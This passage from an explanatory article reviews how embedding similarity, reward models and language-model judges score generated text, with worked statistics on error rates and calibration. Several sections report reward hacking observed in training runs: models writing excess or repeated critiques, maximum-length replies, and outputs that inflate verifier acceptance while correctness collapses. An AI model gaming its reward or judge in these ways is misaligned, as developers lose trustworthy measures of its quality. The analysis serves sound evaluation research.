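On plots it had not seen in this training, the model averaged a style score of 0.96. The best of four larger models without the training, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.66. Liu and colleagues also trained separate models for Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy, which scored between 0.81 and 0.98. The best model without such training scored between 0.37 and 0.52 for these novelists.

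All these scores come from the encoder that supplied the reward. Liu and colleagues had also used it to filter the stories they first trained the model on. The results include no reader judgments or scores from another measure of style. The team kept the Austen and Hardy novels out of the encoder's training data but doesn't mention doing so for *Huckleberry Finn*. Holding books out guards against memorised passages, but it can't show whether the stories exploit the encoder's errors.

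The average of 0.96 is another reason for caution, because a score of 1 corresponds to a similarity that only the top quarter of genuine same-author pairs reach. The model may be imitating one book very closely, or it may have learned which features raise the encoder's score. Liu and colleagues say that the score may partly reflect shared words and meaning, and that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated patterns such as similar openings. A reader could soon spot such patterns by comparing some of the stories with *Huckleberry Finn*.

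### Translations and headlines in Tibetan

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, provide better evidence, because they measured more than the reward. They taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The model first learned from 5,000 examples by ordinary supervised training, which means imitating the reference texts word for word. It then practised on the remaining examples with a reward for similarity to the reference. If s is the cosine and τ a threshold, the reward was

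0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ.

With τ = 0.6, for example, a cosine of 0.6 gives a reward of 0, 0.8 gives 0.5 and 1 gives 1. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at about the level the model had reached after the first stage, so the model got no reward for staying below it.

The table compares the results with those of a model trained on all the examples with supervised learning. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures shared wording.

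| Training | Translation: BLEU | Translation: cosine | Headlines: ROUGE-L | Headlines: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first stage only | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.220 | 0.577 |
| First stage, then similarity reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 0.253 | 0.640 |
| Supervised, all examples | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.310 | 0.650 |

The similarity reward also raised the two word-overlap measures, which were not part of the reward. This supports the claim that the model really improved after the first stage. But supervised training on the same data did better on every measure, including cosine similarity itself.

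Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 compare the texts. For translations, it chose the supervised model's output in 59 per cent of cases and the similarity-trained model's in 34 per cent. For headlines, it chose the similarity-trained model's output in 51 per cent of cases and the supervised model's in 35 per cent. Imitating one reference word for word may be less useful for headlines because a headline can take many good forms.

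The similarity-trained translation model also kept more of its general ability, scoring 47.0 on a Chinese reading test compared with 41.8 for the supervised model. Zhang and colleagues credit the kind of training, but the amount also differed. Supervised training went through the data three times instead of once, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) 40 times as high. The similarity-trained model could have forgotten less just because its training changed it less.

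The encoder had learned to place Tibetan sentences close to their Chinese translations, so it could give a high score to text that mixed the two languages. Without a rule that checked the script, the model often produced such mixtures. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward for staying in the right language, which a program can check exactly from the characters alone.

### BERTScore as a reward

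Two teams have tested BERTScore as a reward. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PrefBERT, the team's own scoring model. PrefBERT takes the reference and the new reply together as input and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, rather than computing a cosine. It was trained on about 19,000 rated examples.

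The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on requests for explanations and other free-form answers. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the larger models' replies to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each reply.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4's rating | 3 billion, GPT-4's rating | 3 billion, people's rating |
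|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

Two measures other than the reward confirm the gain from PrefBERT, though the human ratings are weaker evidence because the raters were the system's developers. The size of the gain in the last column is uncertain. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

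Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse, according to GPT-4. For the larger model, the reward rose by about 0.25 during training, while GPT-4's rating fell and people's rating barely changed. That meets the definition of reward hacking, though only mildly. Li and colleagues instead suggest that BERTScore gave too weak a signal and left the model with vague, generic replies.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, found a weak signal in a different task. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers as it reads, and the researchers trained a second model to reconstruct the text from one of these lists. To measure how much content survived, they had a language model answer one question about the gist and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction. A judge then scored the answers against the original text.

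The second model wrote eight reconstructions of each text. Training used the reward to pick a good one and a bad one, and taught the model to prefer the good one. The table shows the results with three different rewards.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
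| Detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore slightly lowered both content scores. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, and BERTScore itself didn't rise, so this isn't reward hacking. The other two rewards are more informative. They raised both content scores while BERTScore fell clearly. A developer who used BERTScore to choose among the four versions would have picked one of the two that preserved the least content. (The same language model supplied the content rewards and the final content scores, so these gains would also benefit from an independent check.)

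### More and more critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report a clearer case of reward hacking. They train language models to compare and criticise two replies and choose the better one. Part of the reward depends on how well the model's criticisms match a human reviewer's. A language model, rather than an embedding comparison, scores this similarity by extracting and comparing the points in both critiques.

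Wang and colleagues first rewarded the model for recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that also appear in its critique. The model learned to write too many critiques. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

For example, suppose the reviewer makes three points. A model that makes three points, two of which match the reviewer's, has a recall of 2/3. A model that makes 30 points, including all three of the reviewer's, has a recall of 1, although 27 of its points match nothing. Precision, the share of the model's own points that match, drops from 2/3 to 1/10. The combined score, calculated as in BERTScore, drops from 0.67 to 0.18.

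The ordinary test before training did not reveal this. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, recall identified the sound ones better than the combined score did (94 against 86 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing all the points). Recall worked well on critiques of normal length, but training then produced a kind of critique that was not in the test.

Switching to the combined score solved the problem only for a while. After longer training, the model began to repeat the same critiques, and its replies became excessively long. The similarity reward rose again while the reward for choosing the better reply fell. Wang and colleagues then instructed the comparing model to look for repeated arguments first. They report these episodes as observations from their experiments and give no figures.

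BERTScore's recall has a similar weakness, because extra text gives each reference token more possible matches. To help BERTScore detect missing endings, He and colleagues recommended giving recall more weight. This may work well for evaluating finished summaries, but it is risky in a training reward. Jiang and colleagues also got very long replies when they simply rewarded the share of keywords that appeared.

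### Other verifiers as a comparison

Verifiers that use no embedding similarity can fail in the same way, sometimes much more severely. In one training run against such a verifier, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

Li and colleagues also tried GRM-llama-3B, a reward model that learned from people's choices between replies and needs no reference text. Within 60 steps, the 3-billion-parameter model being trained was writing replies of the maximum length. In the final evaluation, its replies averaged 710 words, up from 194 before training. GPT-4 rated them 3.99, the highest score of any model the team had trained. The human raters gave them 2.55, well below the 3.21 for the model without further training.

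GPT-4 was a separate measure but still did not detect the problem, probably because language-model judges tend to score long replies higher. A second measure is therefore useful only if it doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. A second encoder trained on similar data, for example, may overrate the same texts as the first.

Training sometimes improves the intended property but damages something else. Zhao and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a reward that combined the gist and detail scores with a check for names and numbers. In one version of their system, the gist score rose from 0.42 to 0.59, but the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6 per cent to 28 per cent. The repetition would not have shown up in either content score, so they counted it separately.

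These cases show how far a reward can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure, but not how often embedding rewards fail. They also suggest simple things to record during training, such as length, repetition and formatting.

### The rephrasing test

Li and colleagues found Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in 81 per cent of the replies from the larger model trained on PrefBERT, up from 29 per cent before training. Their raters often found formatted replies more readable, so the formatting may be a real improvement. But an average rating doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers rather than better presentation.

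A rephrasing test can separate the two. The developer collects replies to the same prompts from before and after training. A language model or an editor then rewrites all of them in the same plain wording and layout, without changing what they say and without knowing which model wrote them. The developer scores the originals and the rewrites with the same check and compares two differences:

total gain = score after training − score before training

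gain in substance = the same difference between the rephrased texts.

The part of the gain that disappears when the texts are rephrased comes from wording. Suppose the average cosine with the reference rises from 0.60 to 0.72 during training, but only from 0.58 to 0.61 in the rephrased versions. Substance then accounts for 0.03 of the 0.12 gain and wording for 0.09, so the model has mostly learned to choose words that score well. The texts from before and after training both need to be rephrased, because rephrasing can itself raise or lower the scores.

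If the text is reworded without changing its content, most of the gain in score should remain when the developer is targeting theme or factual content. When the target is style, most of the gain should disappear, because the wording is what the developer wants to change. If a story about a steamboat still scores close to Twain after an editor has rewritten it in plain modern prose, the score probably reflects the subject more than the style. Tone falls between the two, since a story can be cheerful because of its events, its wording or both.

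The test depends on careful rewriting. A language model may correct a mistake or drop a detail, so someone should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. A gain that survives rewriting also does not prove that the writing is better. If a model has learned to mention the sea in every sentence, the rephrased story will do so too.

People can also raise a score on purpose, because added wording can shift similarity scores across unrelated texts. No safeguard should therefore rely on the score alone.

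## When is a similarity check good enough, and what are the alternatives?

The more harm a check's errors do, the more accurate it has to be. Suppose a newspaper wants to sort 100,000 readers' letters so that its staff see the angriest ones first. A rough similarity score is usually good enough for this, because a misplaced letter does little harm and the score only has to bring angry letters to the top more often than chance would.

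A developer may instead want to track an average, such as the share of a model's stories that turn out gloomy. Errors on single stories don't matter here if the error rates stay the same, because the developer can correct for them. Suppose a check flags a share s of the faulty texts and wrongly flags a share q of the good ones. If a share p of all texts is faulty, the flagged share is

f = sp + q(1 − p), so p = (f − q) / (s − q).

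With s = 0.9 and q = 0.1, 5 per cent of the texts are faulty if the check flags 14 per cent, and 10 per cent are faulty if it flags 18 per cent. The correction fails if a new version of the model changes s or q, for example by writing longer stories.

Rejecting individual texts requires a more accurate similarity score, since each error affects a particular text and perhaps its author. A training reward requires still more accuracy, because training can teach a model to exploit the score's errors (reward hacking). When the score is used to guard against misuse, people look for its errors on purpose. They need only one wording that gets through, so a low error rate on ordinary texts is weak evidence that the guard will stop them.

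### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are faulty, and a check rejects 90 per cent of the faulty texts and 10 per cent of the good ones. It rejects 45 faulty texts and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. The next table applies the same error rates to other numbers of faulty texts.

| Faulty texts in 1,000 | Faulty texts flagged | Good texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are faulty |
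|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Many test sets contain equal numbers of good and faulty texts, as in the top row. If 90 per cent of flagged texts are faulty in such a test, the share will be much smaller in use when 95 per cent of the model's texts are good. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here either, because a program that passed every text would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the check.

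The check catches 45 faulty texts and wrongly rejects 95 good ones, so it is still worth using if letting a fault through does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good text (95 / 45 = 2.1). That is probably true of a sea story, since the model can write another in seconds, and probably false of a student's essay. The check is also useful for sorting, because someone who reads the 140 flagged texts will find a fault in about one in three, compared with one in twenty in the whole collection.

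### How to test a check

Developers have to measure these error rates on their own texts, and they need human labels to do it. At least two people should label each text without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement can mislead when faults are rare. If two people each call 95 per cent of the texts good, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

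κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they agree on 92 per cent of the texts, kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Labels this unreliable can't be used to test anything, so the developer should define the property more clearly before going on.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), 10 people rated each of about 500 sentences for sentiment, and 15 people rated each of about 500 others for toxicity. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which resembles kappa but suits ratings by many people), was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The language-model judges in the study also made larger errors on toxicity, so a developer should expect less from any check on a property that people find hard to rate.

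To tell whether the check responds to the property or to the topic, the developer needs pairs of texts that differ only in the property, such as a cheerful and a gloomy version of the same sea story. A random sample doesn't show this. The check should score the cheerful version higher in nearly every pair, since random guessing would get half of them right. The developer also needs texts that share the property but not the topic. A check for cheerfulness should score a cheerful office story above a gloomy sea story, even if all its examples are about the sea.

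Simple baselines show how much of the result needs an encoder. The developer can score the same texts by length, by how many words they contain from a short list of mood words, or by how many words they share with the reference. Length alone can be a strong baseline. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. The better story was the longer one in 65 per cent of the pairs. The researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the better story, and found that a model trained without this step mostly preferred the longer story.

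*LitBench* also gives good reason to test on fresh texts from the generator in use. A reward model trained on its older stories agreed with the upvotes on 78 per cent of newer pairs. Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked people to choose between the stories that the reward model had ranked highest and lowest. People chose the top-ranked story only 56 per cent of the time. That is little better than guessing, especially for the best and worst of 64, though the stories may have differed less in quality than those on Reddit. Fein and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as confirmation that the model works on machine-written stories. On five other tests, which mostly compare edited or machine-written texts, the same reward model scored between 47 and 67 per cent.

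The sample has to contain enough faulty texts. If a check catches 18 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. If it catches 90 of 100, the range is about 83 to 94 per cent. The developer should look for faults in the texts that passed as well as those the check flagged, because any faults the check missed will be among the texts that passed. The threshold also has to be tested on different texts from those used to choose it.

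The same applies to the alternatives. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent review of research on generated text, in which fewer than 8 per cent of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly compared its judgments with human ones.

### Setting a threshold with a known miss rate

With enough labelled faulty texts, a developer can choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a chosen limit on average. The method is called conformal calibration. Here it is for 99 faulty texts and a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent:

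1. Give each of the 99 texts a suspicion score, such as 1 minus its cosine with the reference.
2. Sort the texts from least to most suspicious.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.05, which gives 5, and use the score of the fifth text as the threshold.
4. Flag every new text that is at least as suspicious as this fifth text.

This works because a new faulty text can fall in any of 100 places in the sorted list, from below the least suspicious text to above the most suspicious one. Five of those places are below the threshold, so if all 100 are equally likely, the check misses the new text with a probability of 5/100.

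With n faulty texts and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score of text number k, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. Sinha used this method to set the thresholds for fabricated answers but rounded up, which slightly exceeds the permitted rate unless (n + 1)α is a whole number. With 629 texts, rounding up allows a miss rate of 32/630, or 5.08 per cent. With fewer than 19 faulty texts and a 5 per cent limit, k is 0, and the only way to guarantee a miss rate within the limit is to flag everything.

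The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 texts is equally likely. This is reasonable if the new text comes from the same source as the other 99, for example if the developer drew all of them at random from one month's output. The assumption fails when the developer changes the model, trains it against the check, or invents the faulty texts instead of collecting real ones. For instance, if Sinha had calibrated a threshold on swapped answers, it would have missed most of ChatGPT's fabrications.

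The 5 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 texts that the developer might have collected. For any one set, the long-run miss rate is typically between about 3 and 7 per cent. With 999 texts, the typical range narrows to between 4.3 and 5.7 per cent.

The guarantee doesn't cover false rejections, because the calculation uses no good texts. A check that scored texts at random would also meet the guarantee, by flagging about 95 per cent of all texts, good and bad. Sinha's check came close to its target on ChatGPT's fabrications but rejected every faithful answer. A developer therefore needs a separate sample of good texts to measure the false rejection rate. The developer can instead calibrate on good texts to limit false rejections, but then there is no limit on misses.

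### Training a classifier on labelled examples

If the developer already has labels, they can also train a classifier. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested a simple kind that gives a new text the most common label among the labelled examples with the nearest embeddings. The paper compared 26 encoders with ten language models on 37 tasks. Eight were classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment in film reviews and tweets, detecting toxic comments and sorting requests to a bank.

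| Model | Classification | All tasks | Cost of one run of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-2 (encoder) | 90.8 | 73.9 | $0.14 |
| Octen-8B (encoder) | 90.1 | 77.2 | $0.11 |
| Jina-v5-Nano (small encoder) | 89.6 | 73.9 | $0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 85.2 | 77.6 | $154 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (language model) | 81.9 | 68.5 | $3 |

Labels account for much of the encoders' lead in classification. Each encoder could use the full set of labelled training examples, whereas the language models got only a description of the task. El Assadi and colleagues tried adding five examples to the prompt with only one language model, and it didn't help, but the encoders had far more examples. Some encoders had also seen similar data in training. The result therefore shows that an inexpensive encoder with labelled examples can beat a language model at detecting tone, but not that cosine similarity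 with a single reference would.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared their judges with Detoxify and Perspective API, two widely used ready-made classifiers for toxic language. On a scale from 1 to 7, the classifiers rated the sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points too low on average, while the judges were off by 0.16. Part of this gap may arise because the classifiers estimate the probability that a text is toxic, and rescaling that probability to run from 1 to 7 doesn't make it measure how toxic the text is. For sentiment, two old programs based on word lists had no more average bias than the judges, but they made larger errors on individual sentences.

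### Reward models and judges on stories

It is harder to say which of two stories is better written than whether a review is positive. Researchers often train reward models for this. The usual kind gives each text a score r and learns from pairs in which people preferred one text to the other. It treats the probability that people prefer text A to text B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

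On *LitBench*, the best reward models of this kind agreed with Reddit upvotes 78 per cent of the time, as did the best of another kind, which only name the better story. Both kinds had learned from 43,827 earlier pairs of Reddit stories. Among ready-made judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73 per cent, GPT-4.1 reached 70 per cent, and the weakest small model reached 58 per cent. A plain linear model using features extracted from embeddings got 61 per cent, so the embeddings contained some information about what readers liked, though not much.

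Upvotes also depend on jokes, famous usernames and good timing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses trained annotators instead. Its 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts were chosen so that neither text in a pair has obvious errors or is much longer than the other. On these pairs, 14 ready-made judges averaged 54 per cent, and the best reached 69 per cent in English. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 53 per cent. That average is slightly uncertain because two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. None of them had been trained on pairs from this collection, whereas the models in *LitBench* had been trained on data from the same forum as their test pairs.

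One reward model did much better, with 82 per cent accuracy in English and 73 in Chinese. It writes out its reasons before choosing, and *Beyond Correctness* concludes that such reasoning may be what matters. But two related models that also write out reasons got only 57 and 63 per cent in English. On *LitBench*, adding written reasons lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. The evidence is mixed, so a developer should test both with and without written reasons.

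Newer judges still often disagree with the annotators. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 526 items from the same collection. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58 per cent and GLM-5.1 59 per cent. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57 per cent and left most of the others unchanged or slightly worse.

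The results for marketing ideas are no better. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that judges' rankings of models typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often changed the ranking. Some judges consistently favoured the work of particular models.

### How judges go wrong

A judge that compares two texts may prefer whichever comes first. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations twice, once in each order. Professional screenwriters had labelled every pair. The researchers kept only the roughly 1,400 pairs for which Gemini gave the same verdict both times and that verdict matched the screenwriters' label. A model they trained on the screenwriters' choices and the verdicts of several language models agreed with screenwriters on 68 per cent of new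 pairs.

Judges also tend to favour long texts and texts by models related to themselves. Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten models 600 answers to very hard questions, along with the correct answers, and asked whether each answer was right. The judges were correct 96.5 per cent of the time on average. This average may be too high, because the labels for most answers came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts. False acceptances made up 81 per cent of their errors with a short prompt and 52 per cent with long, detailed instructions, although accuracy barely changed.

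The choice of model mattered even more. On answers where a few judges dissented, some models' errors were all false rejections, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false acceptances. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so this leniency may reflect a bias toward its own model family. Developers who switch judges should measure both error rates again, as they should after changing encoders.

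The developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. The developer can also combine the ratings of several judges. In the ratings of sentiment and toxicity, averaging three different models reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 35 to 37 per cent. More reasoning seems less useful, since a lower reasoning setting made no difference to accuracy on the hard questions.

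### Is a similarity score worth having at all?

Many people who build products with language models would say that a similarity check isn't good enough. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) advises against BERTScore, cosine similarity and other generic metrics in most applications. It recommends reading outputs to find out what goes wrong, then writing a check for each kind of error, either in code or as a pass-or-fail question to a language model. Its example is an assistant for estate agents that suggests viewings of homes that aren't available. A program can catch this error by looking up whether the home is available, but a similarity check could miss it because a reply offering an unavailable home would be almost as similar to a good reply as a correct one would be.

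El Assadi and colleagues recommend encoders as the default for classification, similarity and clustering, largely because of cost. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the estate agent's problem calls for a specific fact, while the classifiers in *The Embedder's Dilemma* had labelled examples of the distinction they had to make. hamel.dev also makes exceptions for search and for measuring how varied a model's outputs are. The measure of variety is the average similarity over all pairs of outputs, and a high average means the outputs are much alike.

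How much money an embedding saves depends on the number of texts. At the price Sinha paid for a small language model, two cents per 200 answers, checking 5,000 short stories would cost 50 cents and checking a million would cost 100 dollars, so a developer with a few thousand texts has little reason to accept a worse check to save money. The savings become substantial with hundreds of millions of texts or a larger judge. The encoders were also faster, processing between 2.5 and 736 times as many tokens per second as two open language models on the same graphics processor. For some searches, such as finding one author among a hundred, an embedding has been both more accurate and cheaper than GPT-5.2.

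Some users would save less than the comparison of 154 dollars with 11 cents suggests. The 154 dollars is based on Gemini's public price, while the 11 cents is based on the rent for a processor that is always busy. Gemini would cost about 340 times as much as a commercial embedding service, rather than the 1,400 times implied by the rented processor.

### Combining the checks

Developers can combine methods. For the cheerful 100-word sea story, a program can first count the words and look for commas. Any story that fails goes back to the model without further checks. An encoder then scores the rest separately for theme and mood, and stories with clearly good scores on both pass. A language-model judge assesses the others, and a person decides the cases where the judge's verdict is unclear.

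In the earlier example of 1,000 texts with 50 faults, the similarity check flags 140 texts, and the judge reads only those. If the judge rejects 40 of the 45 faulty texts and 5 of the 95 good ones, 89 per cent of its rejections are correct, compared with 32 per cent of the similarity check's flags. But ten faulty texts still get through, five that the similarity check missed and five that the judge let pass. The judge can't catch the faults that the similarity check misses, because those texts never reach it. The similarity threshold should therefore be strict enough to miss very few faults, even if that sends more good texts to the judge. Conformal calibration is a way to set it. A person should also read a small random sample of the texts that passed, to find out whether the miss rate has changed.

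This arrangement saves work only if the score separates many good texts from the faulty ones. If the faults are subtle factual errors, almost every text may still go to the judge, in which case the developer might as well leave out the similarity check.

Passing on doubtful cases requires a way to identify them. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) sets out the goal of a judge whose confidence matches how often it is right, so that easy cases can go to inexpensive models and uncertain ones to better judges or people. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal calibration to put a range around a judge's rating. For example, people and the judge might both rate 99 stories from 1 to 5, and the 90th smallest difference between their ratings might be 0.8. For a new story from the same source, the human rating then has at least a 90 per cent probability of being within 0.8 of the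 judge's. If the pass mark is 3, a story that the judge rates 4.5 passes, while one rated 3.4 goes to a person because its range runs from 2.6 to 4.2.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits a different error rate, the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. An uncertain judge searches the web for evidence. If it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict and a person decides. This error rate is closer to what most users want to know, but a judge could keep it low by declining nearly every case, so the share of cases it decides also matters.

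*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a method that starts with a weak judge and moves to stronger ones only when confidence is low. In one set-up, the weaker models settled most cases. The method is meant to reach a chosen level of agreement with people in at least 90 per cent of repeated trials. With one series of three judges, it did so in 95 and 93 per cent of trials on two datasets, but in only 79 and 52 per cent on two others. Agreement measured on a limited test set varies by chance, which may explain some of the shortfall, though 52 per cent is far below the target. A guarantee like this also needs testing on the developer's own data.

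In a training reward, the layers need a different form. If the developer simply adds a score for quality to a score for obeying the rules, a well-written story can make up for a broken rule. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, prevent this with a penalty that depends on the group of texts. Suppose three stories earn 7, 8 and 4 for quality, and the one with 8 breaks the word limit. The average is 6.3, so ordinary GRPO would make stories like the rule-breaker more likely. Liao and colleagues subtract a penalty δ from every text that breaks a rule, chosen so that each of these texts ends up at least γ below the new average:

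δ = (nR + nγ − sum of all rewards) / (n − k),

where n is the number of texts, k the number that break a rule and R the highest reward among those k. With γ = 1, δ = (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The rule-breaker drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and training encourages only the story with 7.

The table shows the results for a model with 32 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the writing, and the last column gives the share of IFEval prompts for which the model met every requirement.

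| Reward | Writing score | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Quality and rules with equal weight | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| Quality with the penalty | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| The same, with uninformative groups of texts left out | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and training on rules alone made its writing worse. Training with the penalty improved both instruction following and writing. Liao and colleagues use a prompted language model to check all the rules, including word limits, although a few lines of code would check word limits without error.
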